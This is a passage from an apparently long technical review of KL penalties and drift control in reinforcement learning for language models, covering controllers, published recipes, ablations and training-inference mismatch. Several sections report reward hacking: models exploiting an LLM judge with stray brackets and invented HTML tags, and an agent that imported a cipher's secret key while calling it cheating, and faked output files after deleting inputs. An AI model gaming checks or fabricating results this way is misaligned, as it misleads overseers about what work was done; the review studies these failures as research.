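Here KL is the cumulative drift, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1.

They then varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the coefficient had no measurable effect on the gold score, but penalised runs had a higher proxy score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. A stronger penalty only made the run level off at a smaller KL, much like stopping it early. They set the coefficient to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even their runs without a KL penalty had PPO's usual restraint on each update.

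If the result holds more widely, a controller, a fixed β and early stopping should all give about the same true reward at a given KL. The formula also gives the best target, but an ordinary developer has no gold model from which to fit a and b. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so a target might carry over from a small policy to a larger one. It would not carry over to a different reward model, because b changes with the reward model's size.

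Gao and colleagues also compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Keeping the best of 1,000 moves the policy only about 6 nats from the original, while PPO needed far more KL for a similar amount of optimisation. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare methods, and noted that a very small but well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with little KL. Their gold score measured general response quality, so they didn't test whether refusal or abstention also depends only on KL.

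### From controllers to small fixed coefficients

Ziegler and colleagues, who introduced the controller, used it for only part of their work. For summarisation, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. InstructGPT used a similar value of 0.02, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 for GRPO. A fixed coefficient is simpler to set up because the developer chooses one number instead of an initial β, a target and a horizon.

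In version 0.11 of TRL, adaptive control was on by default, with an initial β of 0.2. In version 0.12, the developers removed the old PPO trainer and gave its name to a newer one, previously called PPOv2, according to the release notes (*Major and breaking changes*). This also removed the adaptive controller. The entry gives no reason and concerns the whole trainer, so it is weak evidence that anyone had judged the controller a failure.

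PPO was no longer central to Hugging Face's TRL library by version 1.0. *TRL v1.0* lists GRPO and RLOO, which both compare several responses to the same prompt, among the library's stable trainers, but not PPO. Many recipes for training reasoning models had meanwhile dropped the KL penalty altogether, so they had nothing for a controller to adjust.

### PID control

Control methods have since reappeared in at least one system. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, trained a vision-language model of 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images and videos with tools for zooming, tracking objects and reading text. The controller for β is a PID controller, a standard engineering design that combines the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the latest change in the error (derivative):

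new β = β · [ 1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · I + 0.10 · (e − previous e) ]

Here e is the relative error and I is the running total of errors, limited to between -5 and 5. The target is 0.15 nats per token, within an allowed range of 0.10 to 0.20. If the KL rises from 0.165 to 0.18, the error goes from 0.1 to 0.2. With a running total of 1, the three terms add 6, 5 and 1 percent, so β rises by 12 percent. Ziegler and colleagues' controller would raise it by 2 percent.

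The extra terms and limits address some of the older controller's weaknesses. The derivative term responds to a rising KL before it is far above the target. The cap on I keeps a long stretch below the target from distorting later adjustments too much. β can't fall below 0.001, so the penalty never disappears, though it may do very little at that level.

| Controller | KL measured from | Target | Change in β when KL is 60% above target |
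|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | sampling policy | 0.003 to 0.03 nats per update | doubles |
| Ziegler and colleagues | starting model | 6 or 10 nats per response | rises 2% |
| Zhou, training | starting model | 0.15 nats per token | rises 18% from the first term alone |
| Zhou, test time | moving average of the policy | 0.15 nats per token | rises 18% from the first term alone |

Pixelis keeps learning at test time, from questions without answer keys, by rewarding agreement among its own attempts. Over 8,000 updates, accuracy rose from 73.0 to 76.5 percent, with a median KL of about 0.16 nats per token. When Zhou removed KL control, the KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that the system needed some KL control, but it doesn't show that PID control does better than a well-chosen fixed β.

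The two phases also differ in what the controller can limit. During training, Zhou measures KL from a frozen copy of the model made after supervised training, so the corridor limits cumulative drift. At test time the reference is a moving average of the policy, and each update combines 99 percent of the old average with 1 percent of the current policy. After 69 updates, half of the original reference has been replaced, and after 8,000 almost none of it remains. A policy that kept moving in one direction at a steady pace would stay about the same distance ahead of this average, so the measured KL would not rise. The supplement also mentions a limit of 0.2 nats from the frozen model in both phases, but the test-time loss contains only the moving reference, and the reported KL is measured from it. The median of 0.16 therefore reflects drift from the recent average, and the model could have moved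 much further from its starting point.

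## Why did reasoning recipes drop the penalty, and what do ablations show?

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty since 2025. They argue that long reasoning has to depart from the starting model, that a rule-based checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, and that keeping a reference copy of the starting model takes up memory and computing time. Experiments comparing runs with and without the penalty give mixed results, which depend heavily on the source of the reward.

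### Long reasoning and distance from the start

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University described an open recipe for training the base model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. They left out the KL penalty, which they considered unnecessary because a model that learns to write long reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point. Showing that this divergence is harmless would have required testing what else had changed in the model, but their main results are all scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

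The results don't show how much the removal helped, either. Standard GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024 and the full recipe scored 50. DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same base model with twice as many training steps. The paper divides the gain from 30 to 50 among five changes, such as skipping questions that the model always or never gets right, but dropping the KL penalty isn't one of them.

A fixed KL penalty of ordinary strength doesn't rule out a large improvement in problem solving. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p, the trained model could solve it every time at a KL of −ln p from the starting model, by giving only the starting model's correct responses in their original proportions. For a problem solved once in 1,000 attempts, that is 6.9 nats. *DAPO* scores a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, so the improvement would raise the average reward by almost 2.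 At a β of 0.04, the penalty would subtract just 0.28.

In practice, training moves the policy much further from the reference model than a higher reward requires, since it also changes wording, layout and length. At 0.01 nats per token, the KL over a 10,000-token response is 100 nats. With β = 0.04, that gives a penalty of 4, twice the entire range of the reward. The most KL that any gain in reward could offset is 2/0.04, or 50 nats, which allows 0.1 nats per token in a 500-token response but only 0.005 in a 10,000-token one. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes these figures, but not the effect of length. A coefficient that suits short answers may therefore be far too strong for long reasoning, which is a good reason to lower it, though not necessarily to remove the penalty.

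*Learning When to Think* (2026) makes a more specific version of the argument. Its recipe trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs. It sets β to zero because the starting model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, so a penalty would discourage exploring those behaviours. This is plausible, but for the same reason a penalty also discourages complying with harmful requests that the starting model nearly always refuses, so removing it could make caution easier to lose.

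### What a rule-based checker protects against

Unlike a reward model, a rule that compares the final answer with a key doesn't become less reliable as the policy drifts. This was the justification for removing the penalty in Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. *DAPO* also uses a rule to avoid reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward. To make the rule easier to apply, it uses a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer is an integer. For instance, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c.

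This works well for mathematics with short answers, but checkers for other tasks can be easier to exploit. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out command-line tasks, with automated tests as the reward and no KL penalty. They later used GPT-5.6 Sol to review their original 14,601 tasks. It flagged 76 percent for having tests too weak to enforce the correct solution, and another 11 percent for giving away the answer in the files available at the start. The researchers repaired most of the flagged tasks and discarded the rest.

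Ivison and colleagues did a light check of the trained 9-billion-parameter agent and found two clear attempts to cheat. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key instead. It called this cheating in its reasoning and submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files and wrote in the expected figures by hand. Both attempts scored zero, but weaker tests might have accepted them. Ivison and colleagues didn't look for the same behaviour in a run with a KL penalty, so these cases don't show whether a penalty would have prevented it.

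A rule can also work exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths word problems, with up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting. A policy could therefore earn more than half the points without solving any problems. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty put too much weight on formatting, which hurt its accuracy.

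*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics, avoids this problem without a KL penalty by multiplying the accuracy reward by the formatting reward, so good formatting can't make up for a wrong answer. When developers can anticipate an exploit, fixing the reward is more precise than keeping the whole policy near its starting point. A KL penalty is more useful against exploits that nobody has anticipated, provided that they require the policy to move far enough from that point.

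### The cost of a reference copy

*Aryabhata 2* removed the penalty because the policy and the reference model together exceeded the memory of two H100 processors. A reference model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training a policy of the same size with the common Adam optimiser often takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Two H100s usually have 160 gigabytes between them, and generating responses takes up some of that, so another 14 gigabytes for the reference model can be too much.

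Computing time is a weaker objection to the penalty. The reference model only has to score finished responses, in a single pass and without computing gradients. In one set of experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds on average and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds, so an extra scoring pass would add little. Developers who train only an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, can also avoid most of the extra memory use, because switching the adapter off recovers the starting model.

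Limited memory is a good reason to drop the penalty whether or not the penalty was useful, so a recipe that dropped it to save memory shouldn't count as evidence that the penalty was harmful.

### What published recipes do

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also removed the KL penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all can improve performance in mathematics.

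| Recipe | Training task | KL penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | competition mathematics | none | long reasoning diverges from the start |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 | tasks with verifiable rewards | none | more room to depart from the start |
| Kimi K2 | tasks with verifiable rewards | kept | stable training |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | reasoning, agent tasks and general requests | varies by domain | better performance |
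| *Aryabhata 2* | science and mathematics | none | memory |
| Ivison and colleagues | command-line tasks | none | higher reward than with a small penalty |
| *Learning When to Think* | choosing how long to reason | none | exploration of rare behaviours |

Most of these recipes use rewards that a program can check, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning. Its developers score reasoning and agent tasks with rules, and general requests with a language model that uses a rubric for each prompt. A developer training on such a mixture has good reason not to apply a choice made for mathematics to the other tasks.

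### Results with and without the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues ran an especially informative comparison because they varied the source of the reward while using models from one family, Qwen2.5. In one group of runs on GSM8K, a rule checked the answers. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. A third group trained models to follow general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, using a reward model trained on the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. They also used GPT-4.1 nano to measure how often the trained model's responses beat reference responses.

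The first four rows below give accuracy on GSM8K, and the other three give win rates on AlpacaFarm.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
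| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a judge checked them, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems if it was trained without a penalty. Models trained this way learned to exploit the judge by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Their scores from the judge rose sharply, while their true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a learned reward model, the penalty improved results at all three model sizes, by 4 to 9 points.

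The rule-based comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty. The researchers used a β of 0.05 on GSM8K without tuning it, but tried two learning rates for the runs without a penalty. They also don't report how much the results of the 1.5-billion-parameter GSM8K runs vary between random seeds, so the half-point difference under a rule means very little. The difference of more than 50 points under a judge is much harder to attribute to chance.

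For AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues did tune β, and they used the win rate during training to decide when to stop each run early. The penalised models still scored higher, so at least in this setting the penalty helped beyond early stopping alone. Gao and colleagues instead found that a penalty acts much like early stopping, but they compared runs at equal KL. The exact gaps in AlpacaFarm win rate are uncertain, because when Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from supervised training onward, the penalised win rate ranged from 25.1 to 38.5 percent.

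Other mathematics experiments favour a weak penalty or none. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) trains models to choose among patterns of reasoning. Removing the KL penalty raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by 2.4 points and a 7-billion-parameter model's by 1.9 on two AIME competitions and GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on competition problems with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy with the two versions of the penalty under which training was stable.

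The pattern changes when the training data is stale. Large runs often generate responses on some machines while others update the policy, so the responses come from a version that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues simulated this while training a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic. Training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with a β of just 0.005 under the same two versions of the penalty. This may be because keeping every version of the policy near a fixed reference also keeps the versions near each other.

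Ivison and colleagues trained on responses from slightly older versions of the model, and their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward, so they trained without one and used other measures against collapse. That makes sense for a developer who wants the highest reward, but their results don't show that the unpenalised model kept more of its other behaviour.

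Reward training sometimes makes a model worse, and a stronger penalty then limits the damage. *Where to Look* (2026) tests whether models can move through a scene to reach a target viewpoint. One model succeeded 24.8 percent of the time after supervised training, but single-turn GRPO reduced this to 15.0 percent with a β of 0.05 and 9.4 percent with a β of 0.01. A measure of badly judged stopping also rose from 2.4 percent to 10.9 percent with the larger β and 23.5 percent with the smaller. These results show that a weaker penalty isn't always better, though they don't include a run without one. A developer with these results would do best to keep the supervised model and fix the training.

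*Target Policy Optimization* removed the KL penalty from GRPO by setting β to zero. With a reward that came only at the end of each attempt, error then rose during training instead of falling. The penalty had measured KL from the sampling policy, so the result shows that limiting change between batches helps. It doesn't settle whether a model should stay near its starting point.

### Why the results disagree

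The source of the reward explains much of the disagreement. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty hurt or made no difference when a rule scored the answers, but it helped when a judge scored answers to the same problems. The reward source can't explain all of the disagreement, because the penalty also made training more stable on Countdown and the command-line tasks, which both had checkable rewards.

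The starting checkpoint may also matter. On GSM8K with a rule-based reward, the penalty hurt the model that started at 3.0 percent more than the one that started at 37.5 percent. Staying close to the starting checkpoint plausibly limits a model more when it has more to learn, but the two models also differed in size. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* complicates this explanation, since its larger model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and still benefited from removing the penalty.

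Short experiments can miss problems that appear later. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a rule-based reward and no penalty. They grouped the problems by how well the model did at the start:

| Initial accuracy of the group | Step 0 | Step 250 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% |
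| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Above 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% |

After step 250, accuracy kept rising only on the easiest problems. The declines elsewhere are small, and without a penalised run we can't tell whether a KL penalty would have prevented them. Still, an experiment that ended at step 250 would have shown only improvement. Shah and colleagues' main comparison of penalties lasted 250 steps, and the command-line agents tended to collapse after 300. The developers of ProRL, who trained for much longer, argued for keeping the penalty and resetting its reference policy.

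How a trainer computes the penalty can also decide the result. With the plain log-ratio in the loss, a nonzero β adds noise but, on average, no penalty. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, this noise destabilised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three of the four coefficients they tried. GRPO's estimator works tolerably in the loss, but when they put it in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. A comparison that used the log-ratio in the loss or GRPO's estimator in the reward would make KL penalties in general look bad.

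GRPO's usual version has a problem of its own, which the developers of *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrected. Let r be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. When the policy samples that token, GRPO's KL term pushes its log-probability up with a weight of

β · (r − 1)

Suppose the reference gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the policy has reduced it to 0.001. Then r is 500, and with a β of 0.04 the weight is about 20. In a group of eight responses, the reward can't contribute a weight of more than about 2.6 for any token, so a single rare token can dominate the update. The correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy. When those two are equal, the weight becomes

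β · ln r

which is only 0.25 in this example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* blames the uncorrected version for noisy updates that can make training unstable. Some of the harm that developers attribute to staying near the reference model may therefore come from the way they estimated the KL.

Shah and colleagues provide some evidence that the form of the KL penalty matters. With a β of 0.05, they compared GRPO's version of the penalty with the plain log-ratio in the reward. For a Qwen model trained on mathematics, the log-ratio version scored 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For a Llama model, the relative gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the science subjects. The penalty's form can matter as much as a moderate change in its strength, and its effect on the trained task doesn't predict its effect on other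 tasks.

The choice of tests matters most for judging a model's caution, which none of the comparisons above measure. Some developers did test beyond the trained task. After training without a penalty, the 9-billion-parameter agent from Ivison and colleagues improved from 44.0 to 53.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and from 73.3 to 91.1 percent on AIME problems. But in all these tasks the model should produce an answer. A model could improve on every one of them while refusing fewer harmful requests or guessing more often when it doesn't know.

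### Penalties for some prompts or tokens only

A developer can vary the KL penalty by domain, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* does. This could preserve a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests better than the weak penalty on mathematics would suggest. Suppose a training run applies no penalty to mathematics problems but applies one to ordinary requests. If learning mathematics makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, its answers to them will move away from the reference model's, and the penalty will counteract that change as long as the penalized requests include harmful ones.

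*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to training in stages. The researchers trained a model first on mathematics and then on chat. During the second stage, they penalised the model for changing its responses to mathematics prompts, using a batch at each step from 512 they had set aside. They put no KL penalty on the chat prompts, where the model was supposed to change.

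They tried both directions of KL. The usual reverse KL worked best with a β of 0.001, the smallest of the three values they tried. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it penalises the policy heavily for no longer giving answers that the reference gives. It worked best with a β of 1, which suggests that the same β can have very different effects in the two directions.

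These experiments were meant to preserve mathematical ability, but the method doesn't depend on the subject. A developer could fill the prompt set with harmful requests, questions that lack necessary information, or choices between safe options and gambles. This would address the weakness InstructGPT's developers encountered when they applied the penalty only to training prompts. But it would protect only the kinds of caution the developer thought to include, and it would need a reference model that handled those prompts well.

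In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) proposed weighting the penalty at each token by how certain the pretrained model was, so the policy can explore more freely where that model was unsure. In a long calculation, this might let the policy try different methods while keeping the grammar and notation intact.

Weighting the penalty by the starting model's confidence would protect clear refusals better than hesitant ones. Suppose the weight is the probability of the starting model's most likely next token. If the model opens a refusal with "Sorry" 99 percent of the time, the penalty on that token keeps nearly its full strength. If it is equally likely to refuse or comply with a borderline request, the penalty is half as strong.

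The penalty can also depend on the difficulty of the question, as in a method called APO. If a developer measures difficulty by how often the model answers correctly, the questions it can't answer count as the hardest. A schedule that relaxes the penalty on hard questions would then give the model the most freedom to change on the questions where it should admit that it doesn't know.

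## What limits drift when there is no penalty?

Setting β to zero removes the pull towards the starting model, but a policy can still move only so far in a finite run. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training shows the log of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with GRPO and no penalty. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed, while the KL from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated. Several features of ordinary training slow a policy's drift, but few limit how far it can eventually go.

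### Learning from its own responses

The training responses come from the policy itself or a recent version of it, so training can't reward a behaviour that the policy never shows. Ivison and colleagues trained their command-line agents on 256 responses per update for 500 updates, or 128,000 responses in all. If a behaviour had a constant one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 12 percent. At one in a thousand, it would appear about 128 times, and a reward that favoured it could start to reinforce it. A very firm refusal is therefore partly protected, even from a reward that favours complying. The protection is only partial because training on other responses changes the shared parameters, which may make complying common enough to appear.

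GRPO gets no gradient from a group with identical rewards, so a question also stops changing the policy once the policy answers it correctly every time. Larger groups weaken this limit because they are more likely to include a gamble. If 5 percent of responses are gambles, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain none, but only about a fifth of groups of 32 do.

Developers also work around uniform scores to save computing time. Ivison and colleagues discarded groups of responses with uniform scores and drew new prompts until the batch was full. On an easier set of tasks, which the model increasingly solved every time, updates continued, but by the end of training each one required seven times the minimum number of responses.

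### Small steps in a long run

PPO's clipping limits drift less than it appears to. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that clipping produces the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. That coefficient is zero until the probability ratio passes the clipping boundary in the direction the reward favours. Beyond the boundary, the penalty exactly cancels the sample's gradient, so the sample stops pushing the policy further but doesn't pull it back. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after a new batch, because the current policy and the sampling policy are still identical and every ratio is 1, so it never restrains a trainer that takes only one step per batch.

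Without a penalty, the learning rate controls how fast the model drifts. Ivison and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.000001 with a version of the Adam optimiser, which usually changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per update. Over 500 updates, each parameter could move by roughly 0.0005. Changes this small were enough to raise their 9-billion-parameter agent's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line tasks, from 41.9 to 57.2 percent.

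Even when each update is limited, a policy can drift far over a whole run. Suppose the model that gambles 5 percent of the time can raise its log-odds of gambling by at most 0.01 per update. The KL of each update is then at most 0.0000125 nats. If the reward always favours gambling, the model can reach 12.5 percent after 100 updates, which is where a KL penalty with a β of 0.1 would have held it, and 88.7 percent after 500. The KLs of those 500 updates sum to about 0.004 nats, but the final policy's KL from the starting model is 2.31 nats.

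More generally, if no update can raise the log-probability of any response by more than c, then after T updates

cumulative drift ≤ c · T

The limit on drift grows in proportion to the number of updates and is usually too loose to matter in practice. Even if PPO's clipping strictly capped the growth in each token's probability at 20 percent per batch, the token's log-probability could still rise by 0.18 nats per batch. Over 500 batches, that would allow a 1,000-token response to drift by about 91,000 nats.

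A learning rate that shrinks over the run limits the total drift. If the cap in the gambling example fell steadily from 0.01 to zero over the 500 updates, the model could reach at most 39 percent. But that limit depends on the developer ending the run there, and a second run from the new checkpoint would reset it.

### RL's Razor

Training a policy on its own responses may also affect which solution it finds. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that, among the many policies that do well on a new task, on-policy training favours those close in KL to the starting model. They argue that this is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

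"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can, with dozens of different settings for each task. The language models were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks, covering abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. The GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier performance as they improved on the new task. The supervised models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

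To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many runs that trained to convergence, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and likewise for odd ones, so the classifier could be fully correct in many different ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

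When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL, the supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. That figure is for the classifier only, though Lambert's lecture quotes it without saying so. For the language models, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

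This result uses forward KL, KL(starting model || policy), which is the reverse of the usual penalty, and measures it on prompts from the new task. In the gambling example, the usual KL can't exceed 3.0 nats even if the model never takes the sure money again, while forward KL grows without limit. In the classifier, the usual KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58, so the small weight changes produced by a low learning rate are poor evidence that behaviour has stayed the same.

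Two further tests support the idea that the solution training reaches matters more than the algorithm used to reach it. For the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found the fully correct set of labels closest in KL to the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second test, supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

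Another experiment tested whether the advantage came from punishing wrong answers, which ordinary supervised training doesn't do. On the chemistry questions, an on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO. A method that punished wrong answers but used no responses from the model being trained behaved like supervised training. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own responses.

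Their theoretical argument covers pass-or-fail rewards. It treats training as alternating between keeping only the passing responses and fitting the policy to them. Under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the always-passing policy with the lowest KL from the starting model, this time measured in the usual direction. That policy is Dymetman's filtered model, if the model being trained can represent it.

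Ordinary gradient steps don't follow that path exactly. Suppose again that the model starts by gambling with a warning 4 percent of the time and without one 1 percent of the time, and that both gambles earn the same reward. Under the theorem, the ratio of gambles with a warning to those without would stay at 4 to 1. Under plain gradient ascent, with each response's logit as a separate parameter, it reaches about 56 to 1 by the time the model gambles 95 percent of the time. The KL is then 2.80 nats, compared with a minimum of 2.65 for that gambling rate. Training has stayed close to the nearest solution in KL but has considerably changed the balance between two responses with equal reward.

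The evidence for RL's Razor is good for moderate-sized models and general abilities, but weaker for caution, because none of the six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or avoids gambles. The fit also pools supervised and reinforcement learning runs, so it doesn't show how well KL would rank several reinforcement learning runs that all stayed fairly close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't test training on responses from older versions of the policy, although many large runs now train this way.

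### Controlling distance from the sampling policy

By 2026, developers of tool-using agents were focusing less on distance from the starting model and more on distance from the sampling policy. Lambert links this to long episodes and to how large training systems generate text.

These systems use one program, the inference engine, to write responses quickly and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. The two engines do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This engine mismatch tends to be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are used. The training engine may also update the weights while the inference engine is still writing, so one long response may come from several versions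 of the policy.

The mismatch, like the KL, adds up over the tokens of a long response. The tasks that Ivison and colleagues used often took more than 20 turns, with the model issuing a command and reading the result in each. In their runs, instability increased after 10 turns, and it didn't appear in pilot experiments with fewer than 5. They don't report a controlled test of turn count, so other differences between short and long tasks may have contributed.

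In principle, a trainer can correct for the mismatch exactly by weighting each token by the ratio of the probabilities that the training and inference engines assign to it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this correction is unbiased but very noisy, because the ratio becomes huge on the few tokens where the two probabilities differ sharply. Several newer methods mask these tokens, leaving them out of the update.

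| Method | What it compares | When it drops a token |
|---|---|---|
| IcePop | the two engines, with the same weights | the probability ratio is outside a set range |
| GLM-5's agent training | current policy and the probabilities recorded during generation | the ratio is outside a set range |
| Kimi's log-ratio interval | current policy and sampling policy | the logarithm of the ratio is outside an interval |
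| DPPO | current policy and sampling policy | the probability has moved too far and the update would move it further |

The Ling Team at Inclusion AI introduced IcePop in *Every Step Evolves* (2025) and proved that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a fixed percentage at each training step. For their trillion-parameter model, they kept tokens with a ratio between 0.5 and 5 and set the KL coefficient to zero. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, adopts the method with a range from 0.5 to 2 and removes the KL term to speed up improvement. It uses β for the upper end of that range, so its "β = 2" isn't a KL coefficient. IcePop compares the two engines at the same weights, so it doesn't measure how far training has moved the policy.

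Kimi's interval has much the same effect on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio between 0.5 and 5 becomes a log-ratio between −0.69 and 1.61. According to Lambert, Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. Ackermann and colleagues, however, list K2 among the recipes that kept a penalty. Both could be right if K2's penalty measures distance from the sampling policy.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) limits updates by how much probability has moved rather than by PPO's probability ratio. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of about 0.81, which stays above the ordinary lower clipping limit of 0.8. A token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100 and exceeds the upper limit, though hardly any probability has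 moved. The simplest version of DPPO measures the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

One test of DPPO used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so a stable training method should eventually solve them all. Methods with no limit on distance from the sampling policy collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. DPPO, which limits this distance, stayed stable and came close to a perfect score. In a further test to find the cause of the collapse, training became stable after blocking only the updates that lowered a token's probability when it had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These were at most 0.5 percent of all updates.

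The choice of policy from which to measure change also mattered. Many open-source trainers measure it from old probabilities recomputed in the training engine. When Qi and colleagues made DPPO do this, it collapsed too. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this can fail. If the trainer recomputes the probabilities at the start of each batch's updates, clipping limits only the change made during those updates. It doesn't limit the mismatch between the engines or any change to the model between writing the responses and the recomputation.

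For a cautious model, DPPO limits how far a likely refusal can fall more tightly than clipping does, but it lets an unlikely compliant answer rise much further. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99 percent of the time, and the reward discourages refusal. Within a single batch, clipping keeps lowering this probability until it reaches about 79 percent, whereas DPPO stops at 89 percent with the threshold of 0.1 that Ivison and colleagues used. But if a compliant opening has a probability of 0.1 percent, clipping stops increasing it at 0.12 percent, and DPPO at 10.1 percent. Both methods allow the change to continue in the next batch, so nine batches at DPPO's limit would take "Sorry" from 99 to 9 percent.

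Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that DPPO stops a token's probability from moving further past a boundary but doesn't bring it back. Their alternative reverses the gradient beyond the boundary, which pulls the policy back, but only towards the sampling policy. If the sampling policy has already lost some of its caution, the pull won't restore it. Better control of this kind may even increase cumulative drift, because a run that doesn't collapse can continue for longer.

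*GLM-5* also addresses drift across the whole pipeline. Its developers found that training for one goal after another can gradually erode earlier abilities, so they added a final stage that uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. Each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this is the negative of the KL from the teacher, so the final stage brings back a form of KL penalty with older checkpoints as the reference. It could restore lost refusals if the teacher still refused and the prompts included harmful requests.

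### When the bias towards nearby solutions protects caution

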